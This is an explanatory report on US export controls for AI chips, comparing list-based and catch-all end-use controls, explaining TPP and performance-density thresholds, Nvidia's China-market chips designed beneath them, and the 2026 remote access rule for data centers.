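# Catch-all controls versus list-based controls for governing AI chips

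## Two ways to decide which chip exports need a license

Export controls are rules that bar companies from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without the government's permission, usually a license. The United States applies them to the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The stated aim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), is to limit China's access to advanced chips and to the computing and AI applications that depend on them. Most chip sales have nothing to do with that aim, and there are two basic ways for the rules to pick out the ones that do.

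A list-based control depends on what the item is. The government publishes a list of products, usually with technical specifications, and a chip that meets the specifications needs a license for certain destinations. An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for, and the seller needs a license when it knows that the buyer intends a forbidden use. Some end-use controls also cover items that the list leaves unrestricted. These are called catch-all controls, as are controls on particular buyers that cover such items.

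The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls on chips. These controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items that also have military uses. The EAR's legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the Commerce Department use both list-based and catch-all controls (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025).

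Both methods are decades old, but the present chip rules began in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added advanced AI chips to the list and restricted items for use in supercomputers and chipmaking in China. BIS was already restricting sales to Chinese military users by 2020, so the think tank CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* slightly overstates the change when it treats these end-use restrictions as the first US ones outside weapons of mass destruction. BIS tightened the chip entry in 2023. In January 2025 it issued a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced and formally withdrew on 19 November 2026.

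### One sale, four questions

Suppose a US company has agreed to sell several thousand AI servers to a data center operator in Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets out the facts that decide whether the company needs a license. What is the item? Where is it going? Who will receive it? What will they do with it? (There is a fifth, about other conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project, which rarely matters for an ordinary server sale.)

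To answer the first question, the company looks for its servers on the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and some fast memory, and entry 4A090 covers computers containing such chips. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. If the chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. For example, a chip that can do 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second (500 × 16 = 8,000) or 900 trillion 8-bit ones (900 × 8 = 7,200) has a TPP of 8,000. The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the applicable chip area in square millimetres. If this chip's area is 800 square millimetres, its density is 10.

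The company can do this arithmetic from a data sheet before it has any customers. If it is unsure which entry applies, it can ask BIS, which must answer. Items subject to the EAR that match no entry go into a residual category called EAR99.

The exporter next checks the destination. For most listed items, this means looking it up in a table called the Country Chart, but for AI chips the regulations specify the destinations in their text. Exports to China need a license because it belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Since 19 November 2026, exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have also needed one because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high, although buyers there with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the seller files certain reports. Japan is in neither set of countries, so the list-based controls allow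 the company to ship there without a license.

Those two questions make up the list-based control. They fall under the EAR's "product controls", whose limits depend on the list and the destination. The remaining questions belong to a separate set of prohibitions on activities, which apply to everything subject to the EAR, listed or not, unless a particular rule narrows them. A license exception, which is a standing permission to ship without applying for a license, can often lift a list-based requirement but generally cannot lift one of these prohibitions.

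If the Japanese operator is the subsidiary of a Chinese company, the sale needs a license after all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that, since November 2023, the requirement has depended on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of where the buyer itself is located. Lawyers call a rule that depends on who the buyer is an end-user control. The best-known example is the Entity List, on which BIS names companies and institutions that it regards as a threat to US security or foreign policy.

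Now suppose the operator is wholly Japanese but plans to rent the servers' computing power over the internet to an AI developer in Shanghai. The first three answers stay the same, because the same chips are going to Osaka and a Japanese firm will own them. The fourth answer changes, which brings in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule of 19 November 2026. (Because of an executive order, its text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where others write AI.) Under this remote access rule, the US company needs a license if it knows that the servers are for a data center that will give a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A law firm's note to clients, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold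 for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. Whether the same servers need a license can therefore depend on who rents them and what the tenant runs on them.

### What the seller has to know

The answers to the first two questions do not depend on what anyone knew or intended. Under the EAR, a company that classifies its server under the wrong entry still needs the license that the correct entry requires. An end-use control, by contrast, usually applies only if the seller had "knowledge" of the forbidden use when it made the sale.

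Under the EAR, a company can be treated as knowing something it chose not to ask about. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is so or will become so, and it can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or willfully avoids them. For example, a sales manager who deletes a message headed "Shanghai tenant" without reading it has not protected the company. The high-probability test has been in the EAR since 1996. The New York University blog Compliance & Enforcement points out that the same concept has governed US foreign bribery law since 1988, where the usual problem is a company that avoids learning what its agent does with the money.

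Sellers may not ignore "red flags", and guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to look for them. These are abnormal circumstances which suggest that an item is headed for an inappropriate use, user or place. A small operator with few local customers that orders ten times the computing power it could need would be an obvious case, but many are less obvious.

The standard covers a seller who ignores warning signs, but as the Congressional Research Service observes, it also limits a company's liability for what eventually happens to its exports. If the Japanese operator lies convincingly and finds its Shanghai tenant only after delivery, the US company has probably not broken the rule. The operator may have, since the remote access rule also covers a later change of use. A seller who cannot tell whether its doubts amount to a "high probability" may also turn the customer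 away to be safe. Refusing or delaying lawful sales to avoid the risk of breaking the law is usually called overcompliance.

BIS can remove the doubt in a particular case by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that the company needs a license from then on for stated items, uses or customers. The company then needs a license for those sales regardless of its own reading of the situation. A seller who already had knowledge cannot use the absence of a letter as an excuse.

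### How far an end-use control reaches

End-use controls vary widely in the range of items they cover. The oldest ones concern weapons of mass destruction and, according to CSIS, cover almost any item. The chip-related ones are more mixed. Section 744.23 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, contains several rules, each with its own scope. One is the supercomputer rule, in force since October 2022, which covers items for very large computers in China and other restricted destinations.

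| Rule | What triggers it | Items it reaches | A catch-all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons rules (sections 744.2 to 744.4) | Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles | Almost any item | Yes |
| Chip plant rule (part of section 744.23) | Work on chips at an advanced chip plant in Country Group D:5 or Macau | Any item subject to the EAR | Yes |
| Supercomputer rule (part of section 744.23) | Building, running or repairing a supercomputer in those places | Chips and computers under a set of named entries | In part |
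| Remote access rule (section 744.24) | A data center giving significant computing power to companies with headquarters in those places | Advanced AI chips and computers already on the list, plus related items | No |

The chip plant rule is a catch-all because it can require a license for items that appear nowhere on the list. A US firm can sell a water pump to a Chinese brewery without a license, but it needs one if it knows the pump will help make chips at an advanced plant. The supercomputer rule falls between a catch-all and a list-based control. Some of the entries it names, such as 3A991 and 4A994, cover lesser chips and computers that the list alone would mostly let a seller ship to China without a license, so the rule covers some items the list misses.

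The remote access rule requires licenses for more places and customers, so a sale to Japan can now need one, but it adds no new products. If a company designs a chip that falls just outside 3A090, neither the list nor the remote access rule covers it, which is easy to miss when the rule is called an "end-use control."

Writers use "catch-all" and "end-use controls" inconsistently, which makes some of the debate hard to follow. CSIS treats the two terms as synonyms and defines end-use controls as restrictions on otherwise uncontrolled items. That definition would exclude the remote access rule. Cremean includes the Entity List among catch-all rules. An argument for "catch-alls" in one document may therefore concern a narrower power, or a much broader one, than an argument for "end-use controls" in another.

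### Where the disagreement lies

US law has long used list-based and end-use controls together, so the debate is about which to rely on more. The October 2022 rule used both, as did the November 2026 rule, which created one license requirement for five countries and a separate one for a type of data center. Even when a company has to apply for a license because a chip is on the list, BIS also considers the buyer and the intended use when deciding whether to grant it.

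One camp wants license triggers that firms cannot design around. Its best evidence is the Congressional Research Service's report that Nvidia and AMD tuned chips for China to fall just below the thresholds while leaving them useful for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) similarly presents the new end-use control as a way to stop companies from avoiding shipment limits by renting the chips in a third country. In *Don’t Forget the Catch-All Basics*, published by Georgetown University's CSET, Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf argue more generally that long-standing catch-all controls can already address some of the military and weapons threats that worry people about AI. However, they discuss AI systems such as large language models, so applying their argument to hardware takes a further step.

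Others want published limits that firms can plan by. In *SIA Public Comments on GAAFET IFR* (2024), on a rule about the transistor technology used in the most advanced chips, the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to clarify vague provisions in a published FAQ or a revised rule. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), from the audit office of the US Congress, found similar complaints from companies about the chip rules. Both documents show how much companies value knowing in advance what the rules cover, but not that lists are clearer than end-use controls. The transistor rule was itself list-based, and the rules GAO studied contained both kinds. Cremean argues on policy rather than compliance grounds that any future AI controls should be narrowly written, and leaves room for new list-based ones as the technology develops.

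The chip industry does not always take this second position. In comments on "foundational" technologies, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) urged BIS to use end-use and end-user controls "as part of, or instead of, list-based controls". SEMI, the trade body for chip equipment makers and their suppliers, has also argued against controlling a whole technology where a more targeted end-use or end-user control would be enough. Companies probably prefer whichever control is narrower in the case at hand. A rule limited to military uses is attractive when the alternative is a license for every sale of a common technology, but an end-use rule is less attractive when it covers something as widespread as renting out servers.

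The third position, held mainly by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is to combine the two. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, kept the license requirement for sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or lesser chips to China and Macau, but replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The remote access rule goes further by including a computing-power threshold in the end-use control. A data center's Chinese business triggers the license requirement only above 12,000,000 TPP. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster is advising clients to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up computing power across linked sites.

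## How performance thresholds work and how firms design beneath them

A designer can calculate a chip's TPP and performance density long before the chip is made, and Nvidia has made a series of chips for China that fall just below the limits in entry 3A090. Some of those chips lost very little that mattered for AI, while others lost most of their speed.

### Scoring a real chip

AI software spends most of its time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each result to a running total. Engineers call one such step a multiply-accumulate. In the October 2023 version of the entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built its formula around that step:

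TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. The formula includes the 2 because chip makers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet.

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. (A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses this figure as its unit of computing power.) The older A100 can perform 312 trillion, so its TPP is 4,992.

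Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. Speed usually doubles when the numbers are half as long, which leaves the product about the same (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Nvidia's B300, from 2025, is an exception. It scores 36,000 at both 16 bits (2,250 × 16) and 8 bits (4,500 × 8), but 56,000 at 4 bits (14,000 × 4). The highest result counts, so its TPP is 56,000.

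Data sheets often list several speeds for the same format, and the entry specifies which one to use. Many chips run faster on "sparse" data, where they can skip the zeros, but TPP uses the lower figure for ordinary dense data. BIS takes the highest dense speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so a company that exaggerates in its marketing raises its chip's score.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with modern three-dimensional transistors count toward the area. CSET reports that a Commerce Department official clarified in November 2023 that the area includes on-chip caches but not separate stacks of memory. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and a die area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4. The A100's is about 6.0.

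A maker cannot lower a powerful chip's score by splitting it into several weaker ones on the same circuit board, because the calculation covers everything on the board. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security has confirmed that 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip, not the combined performance of all the chips in a computer. A buyer can therefore make up for weaker chips by using more of them, as far as money, electricity and the connections between chips allow.

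### The 2022 entry and the slower link

The first version of 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in October 2022, required a license to export a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. It had to score 4,800 or more on an earlier form of TPP and be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Traffic between the chip and its own memory did not count toward the 600 gigabytes.

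The A100, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second, only just met both conditions, while the H100 met them easily. Because the control applied only to chips that met both, Nvidia had to lower only one number, and it chose the link speed. The A800 and H800 use essentially the same silicon as the A100 and H100, with the link cut to 400. Nvidia also reduced the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations but AI developers rarely use. Both chips kept their full speed on AI work, so the H800 matched the H100 on the entry's own measure of speed.

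The slower link did make training large models less efficient. Companies train these models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results continually, so a slow link leaves them waiting longer. Programmers can recover some of that time by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and used techniques of this kind to offset the weaker link. DeepSeek is only one example, with an unusually skilled team, and its engineers had to spend effort on a problem that was milder for H100 owners. Still, the limit on link speed is weak because good software can partly undo it.

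The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to a similar view within a year. In its 2023 rule, it wrote that chips outside the original entry could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it dropped the transfer rate as a criterion. In its summary, BIS attributed the change to public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the first rule's effect. The A800 and H800 then needed licenses because of their processing speed alone.

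### The 2023 entry and the slower chip

Removing the transfer rate left an obvious workaround. If the only limit was a TPP of 4,800, a company could sell three or four smaller chips in place of one large one. BIS added performance density to prevent this. For chips meant for data centers, the 2023 entry has four tests, and meeting any one of them is enough:

| Test | TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
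|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days ahead, which BIS can refuse |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days ahead, which BIS can refuse |

The figure of 5.92 makes sense in terms of chip size. A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 and a density of 5.92 would measure 811 square millimetres (4,800 ÷ 5.92), about the size of the A100 or H100 and close to the largest die that a factory can make in one piece. A chip a third of that size, built with the same technology, would have a TPP of only 1,600, but its density would still be 5.92, so the second test would cover it.

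CSET suggests that officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600 for all chips but found that this would catch gaming chips and discontinued data center chips. Density separates newer, more efficient chips from older ones with the same total speed. A chip neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as a gaming chip, falls outside the entry if its TPP is below 4,800, and above that it needs only the advance notice.

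A limit on TPP alone would have been weak, because buyers can make up for less powerful chips by ordering more of them. For example, Nvidia later wanted to sell China the B30A, which has roughly half the silicon of the B300. The think tank IFP, which warned against the sale, estimated that a B30A training cluster would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same peak speed and memory bandwidth. A density limit can catch a chip like this because halving the chip leaves its density almost unchanged.

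Nvidia responded to the 2023 entry with the H20. It runs at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, 32 short of the 2,400 in the third test. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate a 23.6-fold gap between the B300 and the best chip exportable under these limits, which implies nearly the same TPP. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100, with much of its computing capacity switched off, so its density is only 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814), below the 3.2 in the fourth test.

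Two other chips for the Chinese market stay under the limits in different ways, and all three were probably designed to do so. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of roughly 3.1, again just under 3.2. The L2 is small and dense, but its TPP of about 1,540 is below 1,600, the level at which the density limit begins to apply.

Nvidia cut the H20's speed by 85% relative to the H100, a far larger reduction than it had made for the A800 or H800. This allowed it to offer high performance on features that the entry no longer measured or had never measured. The H20's link runs at 900 gigabytes a second, as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. It reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with about 3,350 for the standard H100.

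### Why memory matters when a model is running

Memory speed matters much more for some AI tasks than for others. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. The chip can process all the prompt's words together, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of the model it fetches from memory. The model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decoding. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's stored parameters again and does fairly little arithmetic with each one.

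For example, suppose a model takes up 40 gigabytes and has one user. The H20 can read it 100 times a second (4,000 ÷ 40), and the H100 about 84 times, so they can generate at most 100 and 84 tokens a second. The H20 is faster here despite having less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. Its advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can use each read for all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again.

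*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) found the same difference between the two stages. Ning and Wentzlaff searched through possible designs that comply with the US limits, and the best were 27% faster than a restricted chip at decoding but only 4% faster at prefill. The limits therefore hold back prefill, which depends on arithmetic, but leave designers more room to improve decoding. The designs were only modeled, but the H20 suggests that a manufacturer can use the same room in a real product.

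| Chip | Entry it was built for | What Nvidia cut | What it kept | Training models | Running models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 | Link, from 600 to 400 GB/s | The A100's speed (TPP 4,992) | Some loss when many chips work together | Little loss if the model fits on a few chips |
| H800 | October 2022 | Link, from 900 to 400 GB/s, and 64-bit arithmetic | The H100's speed (TPP 15,824) | Some loss, partly recoverable with software | Little loss if the model fits on a few chips |
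| H20 | October 2023 | Speed, from a TPP of 15,824 to 2,368 | The H100's link, with faster memory | Large loss: nearly seven H20s match the arithmetic of one H100 | Slower on long prompts, but competitive at writing answers |

BIS eventually required licenses for the H20 too, through a letter to Nvidia in April 2025.

### Why a published limit attracts designs just below it

Near the limit, a small difference in performance makes a large difference in sales. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 needed a license for China, which BIS would usually refuse. A chip just outside all four tests could be sold to most Chinese buyers in any quantity. Cutting a chip's speed by another 1% costs its maker almost nothing compared with losing those sales, so a company with Chinese customers has a strong incentive to aim for the highest score that needs no license. This is legal, and CSET describes Nvidia's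 earlier China chips as lawful products for a market that the rules had left open.

Cutting a chip's performance is cheap because chip makers already do it. As Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, a die as large as the H100's is likely to contain defects. Nvidia builds in more computing cores than it needs, then permanently switches off the faulty ones and sells the rest as a working product. It already sells several models with different numbers of active cores from the same die. It can make a version for China the same way by switching off more of the chip, which is much quicker than designing a new die.

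A published formula also lets designers see which features they can improve freely. Memory has been the most valuable of these, and its importance is growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years between 2007 and 2025, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. As arithmetic speed outpaces memory bandwidth, a limit on arithmetic alone becomes a less accurate measure of what a chip can do. For example, the H100 and H200 have identical TPP and density. According to IFP, they contain the same logic die, but the H200 has more and faster memory and is better at running models.

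BIS could keep its limits secret so that firms could not design chips just beneath them, but then no seller could tell whether its own chip needed a license. In principle, firms cannot avoid an end-use control by redesigning a chip, since changing the chip's speed does not change what the customer wants it for. The present rules provide only part of this benefit, because the remote access rule covers only advanced chips already on the list.

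A limit is supposed to divide the chips that companies may sell freely from those they may not, so some products will always be close to the line, and not every chip below it is an evasion. A limit should be judged by how much buyers have to give up. The 2022 entry did badly on this measure because buyers kept the full speed of the best American chips. The 2023 entry did much better for training but less well for running models.

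### What a list does well

For its explainer on the 2023 rule, CSET worked out which of more than 100 chips the entry covered, mostly from public documents. Outsiders could not do the same for an end-use control, because the answers would be in customers' contracts and plans. Under a list, the H100 has the same classification whether the seller is Nvidia, a server manufacturer or a small reseller, and honest sellers do not lose business to competitors who ask fewer questions. Once someone has classified a model, a customs officer can check the model number on the shipment against the paperwork without calculating anything, assuming the label is genuine.

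The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took two attempts to arrive at this formula. One commenter complained that the 2022 entry did not define "operations", a word with no agreed meaning in the industry, and BIS conceded that the calculation was ambiguous. The entry defined bit length as the longest of any input or output. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, so a literal reading could have given such a chip twice the score that BIS's worked example implied. The 2023 formula fixed this by using only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

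Even the 2023 rule is confusing in places. In one reply to a public comment, BIS says it is keeping the transfer rate condition, but the new entry doesn't contain one. More importantly, the test for data center chips depends partly on how a company markets its product. CSET expects BIS and lawyers to consider press releases and data sheets as well as features such as high-bandwidth connectors. Two chips with similar circuits could therefore be treated differently because one was marketed to gamers.

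Density is also harder to check than speed. CSET could not find the die area of some chips in its survey and so could not calculate their density. Nvidia publishes less technical detail than it used to, and Del Sozzo and colleagues could not obtain the die area of the B300. The B300's TPP of 56,000 is high enough that it is controlled whatever its density, but for a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, an outsider may need a die area that only the maker knows.

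The list is hardest to apply with certainty at the factory. Chip designers often hire foundries, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to manufacture their chips, and a Chinese designer may send a foundry the files for a chip that 3A090 covers. According to CSET, foundries have no technology to screen those files for TPP or density, so they mostly rely on what the customer tells them. A die's score can also change after it leaves the factory, because chipmakers often disable part of it during testing and packaging. Under the 2023 rule, it is therefore a red flag if a design will go into a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, and a foundry that sees this has to investigate further. At this stage, a list-based control relies on warning signs and customers' answers, as an end-use control does.

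The other main defense of lists is that having to use weaker legal chips can be a serious handicap. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300 delivers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20. Matching one B300's arithmetic would take a Chinese company almost 24 H20s and cost about five times as much, before counting the extra electricity and networking. Against the H200, the B300's advantage per dollar falls to 2.57 times. These figures are rough because they use peak speeds and estimated launch prices. They also ignore memory, so they overstate the loss for decoding. For training, however, they reflect a large cost that the 2023 limits imposed and that buyers of the A800 and H800 had mostly avoided.

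How much the handicap matters also depends on what else the buyer can get. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip in their comparison, is only slightly weaker than the H200. That would make it far faster than the H20. But Huawei's production capacity was about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, so most Chinese buyers could not switch to the 910C, and a cut-down American chip was still worth having.

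### Proposed repairs

The most common suggestion is to measure more things, but whether this helps depends on how the rule combines its conditions. The 2022 entry covered a chip only if it met both of two main conditions, so a firm could avoid the entry by designing a chip that missed either one. Requiring a third condition as well would have weakened the entry. Under the 2023 version, a chip has to stay outside all four tests, which is much harder to do without giving up much performance. If BIS added a memory test in the same way, a chip like the H20 could no longer make up for slow arithmetic with fast memory.

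BIS has already taken a step in this direction for memory chips, but not for finished AI chips. Under rules from 2024 and 2025, 3A090 also covers memory chips whose bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that this part of the entry excludes memory packaged with a processor. A stack of fast memory can therefore need a license when a company ships it alone but not when it is part of an H20.

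Ning and Wentzlaff provide the best evidence that extra measurements would be useful. They combined theoretical speed with features of a chip's architecture and looked at how widely actual AI performance varied among chips with similar scores. With the best combination, the range was up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical speed alone, though the average improvement may be much smaller. A regulator using such a measure could be more confident that two chips on the same side of the threshold had similar AI performance. They also suggest replacing the marketing test with architectural limits, which would define a gaming chip as one that is physically poor at AI. However, companies would have to calculate each added measurement and officials would have to verify it, and some would be harder to find than die area.

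Density limits also have two weaknesses. They do not apply below a TPP of 1,600, which leaves the L2 outside the entry and lets a buyer order large numbers of small chips on separate boards. A designer can also lower a chip's density by adding silicon. Caches count toward the area, so enlarging them would reduce the density and might also make the chip better at running models. The limit still has some effect because silicon is expensive, and a company that has to use an H100-sized die for a seventh of the H100's speed pays more for every unit of computing it sells. How much more depends on manufacturing costs, which BIS does not control.

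A third proposal is to let the limits move with the frontier, for example by setting them at a constant share of the best American chip's performance. Fixed limits get stricter as technology advances. In 2022 the limit of 4,800 was about 30% of the H100's TPP, and by 2025 it was less than 9% of the B300's. Supporters of a moving limit can argue that a fixed one eventually stops companies from selling ordinary, outdated products and gives Chinese competitors a protected market. Opponents can argue that the government may want the gap to widen. One comment in the 2023 rule quotes Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, rejecting the earlier policy of staying only "a couple of generations ahead", and BIS replied that its controls were consistent with his approach.

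How a moving limit is calculated would matter as much as the decision to have one. If BIS had kept the TPP limit at 30% of the best American chip's score, the B300's TPP of 56,000 would have put the 2025 limit at 16,800. The H200, with a TPP of 15,824, would have needed no license for China under that test. But the B300 scores that high because its 4-bit arithmetic is unusually fast. If BIS had measured the best chip at 16 bits instead, the limit would have been 10,800, and the H200 would still have needed a license.

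## How an end-use control works, step by step

A Chinese company that cannot buy a controlled chip may still be able to rent one abroad. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, gained access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips this way, according to Morales's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (2026). The chips were in a Norwegian data center owned by the British company Nscale, and the nominal customer was Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore.

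Spring would have needed a licensed seller to buy those chips, because the list-based requirement depends on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. Renting was different because BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over the cloud is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

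The remote access rule addresses this gap through section 744.24 of the EAR, which still regulates chips. A company may now need a license to send chips to Norway, or to put chips already there to a new use, because of who will rent them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rental itself as an export, but the section does not make it one.

### The conditions

A company needs a license under section 744.24 when all of these conditions hold:

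- It is sending listed AI chips or computers to a foreign country, or handing them over or changing their use within one.
- The items are for a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to or for companies with headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there ("D:5 customers", for short).
- The company has "knowledge" of this, in the broad sense that the EAR gives the word.
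- The computing power is for something other than a commercial recommender system.

The section covers the items in entries 3A090 and 4A090, except for high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, along with associated software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers related ".z" items. Many servers contain encryption and so fall under an encryption entry, where the suffix ".z" marks the ones that also contain advanced AI chips. If the section left out ".z" items, a server with these chips could escape the rule because it contains encryption. The section also covers the slower chips in the second half of 3A090, for which the 2023 list required only advance notice before a sale to China.

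Section 744.24 has no minimum for US content. Normally, a foreign-made product falls outside the EAR if controlled US parts make up only a small share of its value, usually 25% or less. Suppose a Korean firm sells a data center module, with power supplies and cooling, and the US chips inside account for 20% of the price. The module could be exempt under the usual test, but section 744.24 still covers the chips inside it if there is knowledge of the forbidden use.

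A D:5 customer can be anywhere in the world. Spring counts as one because of ByteDance, even though it is a Singaporean company renting chips in Norway. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects data centers and chip exporters to check for direct and indirect ownership or control, but the result can be unclear. If a Chinese company and a Saudi one each own half of a joint venture, it is not obvious that the venture has an "ultimate parent" in China. BIS has tried a numerical test elsewhere, in its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm they owned by 50% or more. It later suspended the rule (Miller Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026).

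The rule's phrases "to or for" and "direct or indirect access" cover more than an ordinary rental. A Tokyo reseller that rents chips and passes them on to a Shanghai developer gives that developer indirect access. The word "for" probably also covers an operator that trains a model on the developer's behalf and delivers only the finished product.

The knowledge test is harder to meet here than in a simple sale to a Chinese buyer, because the seller must know several facts about other companies' business. It may know that a data center has Chinese tenants without knowing how much computing power they rent. A customer's ownership may also be unclear. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for a US stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly, Morales reports. A supplier that read only those filings would have had to look up Spring's owner to find the connection,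 and it would have had good reason to check if it saw that one customer provided most of the revenue.

A company that meets all the conditions can still get permission. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no stated presumption for or against approval.

### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

For a group of identical chips, aggregate TPP is the TPP of one chip multiplied by the number of chips. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. (The slightly lower figure of 15,824 comes from its rounded 16-bit speed.) Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a customer can rent up to 757 H100s without exceeding it. Operators usually install H100s in servers of eight, so the 95th server would put the customer over the limit.

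| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 56,000 | 215 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 4,032,000 | 3 |

By this measure, ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway total 72,000,000 TPP, six times the limit. Three full racks of B300s exceed the limit by less than 1%, and switching off two of their 216 chips would bring them under it.

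BIS wants to keep companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The limit slows training but does not make it impossible. DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. Two thousand H800s would have a combined TPP of about 31.7 million, so a customer just below the limit would need roughly 2.6 times as long to do the same computation, assuming no other bottlenecks.

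TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A customer that rents 10 million TPP for a year gets six times as much computing as one that rents 20 million for a month, but only the second exceeds the limit. Cloud companies also let customers add and release chips as needed. If a Shanghai company normally uses 100 H100s but its contract lets it call on 2,000, either number could count as its "access". An operator can remove this ambiguity by writing a cap into the contract.

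The limit is also tighter for some chips than for others. The B300's TPP score reflects its very fast 4-bit arithmetic, but a customer may want to train a model at 16 bits. At 16 bits, 214 B300s are about 36% slower than 757 H100s, although both groups are just below 12,000,000 TPP. An operator with Chinese customers might therefore reserve its older chips for them and give the newer ones to other customers.

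### One data center as its customers change

Suppose the Osaka operator from the earlier example has 2,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 31.7 million. The chips are the same in every row of this table.

| Who is renting | TPP for D:5 customers | Does section 744.24 require a license? |
|---|---|---|
| Only Japanese companies | None | No |
| A Shanghai AI developer rents 500 chips | 7.9 million | No |
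| The developer expands to 800 chips | 12.7 million | Yes |
| The developer keeps 500, and a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary rents 300 | 12.7 million between them | Unclear |
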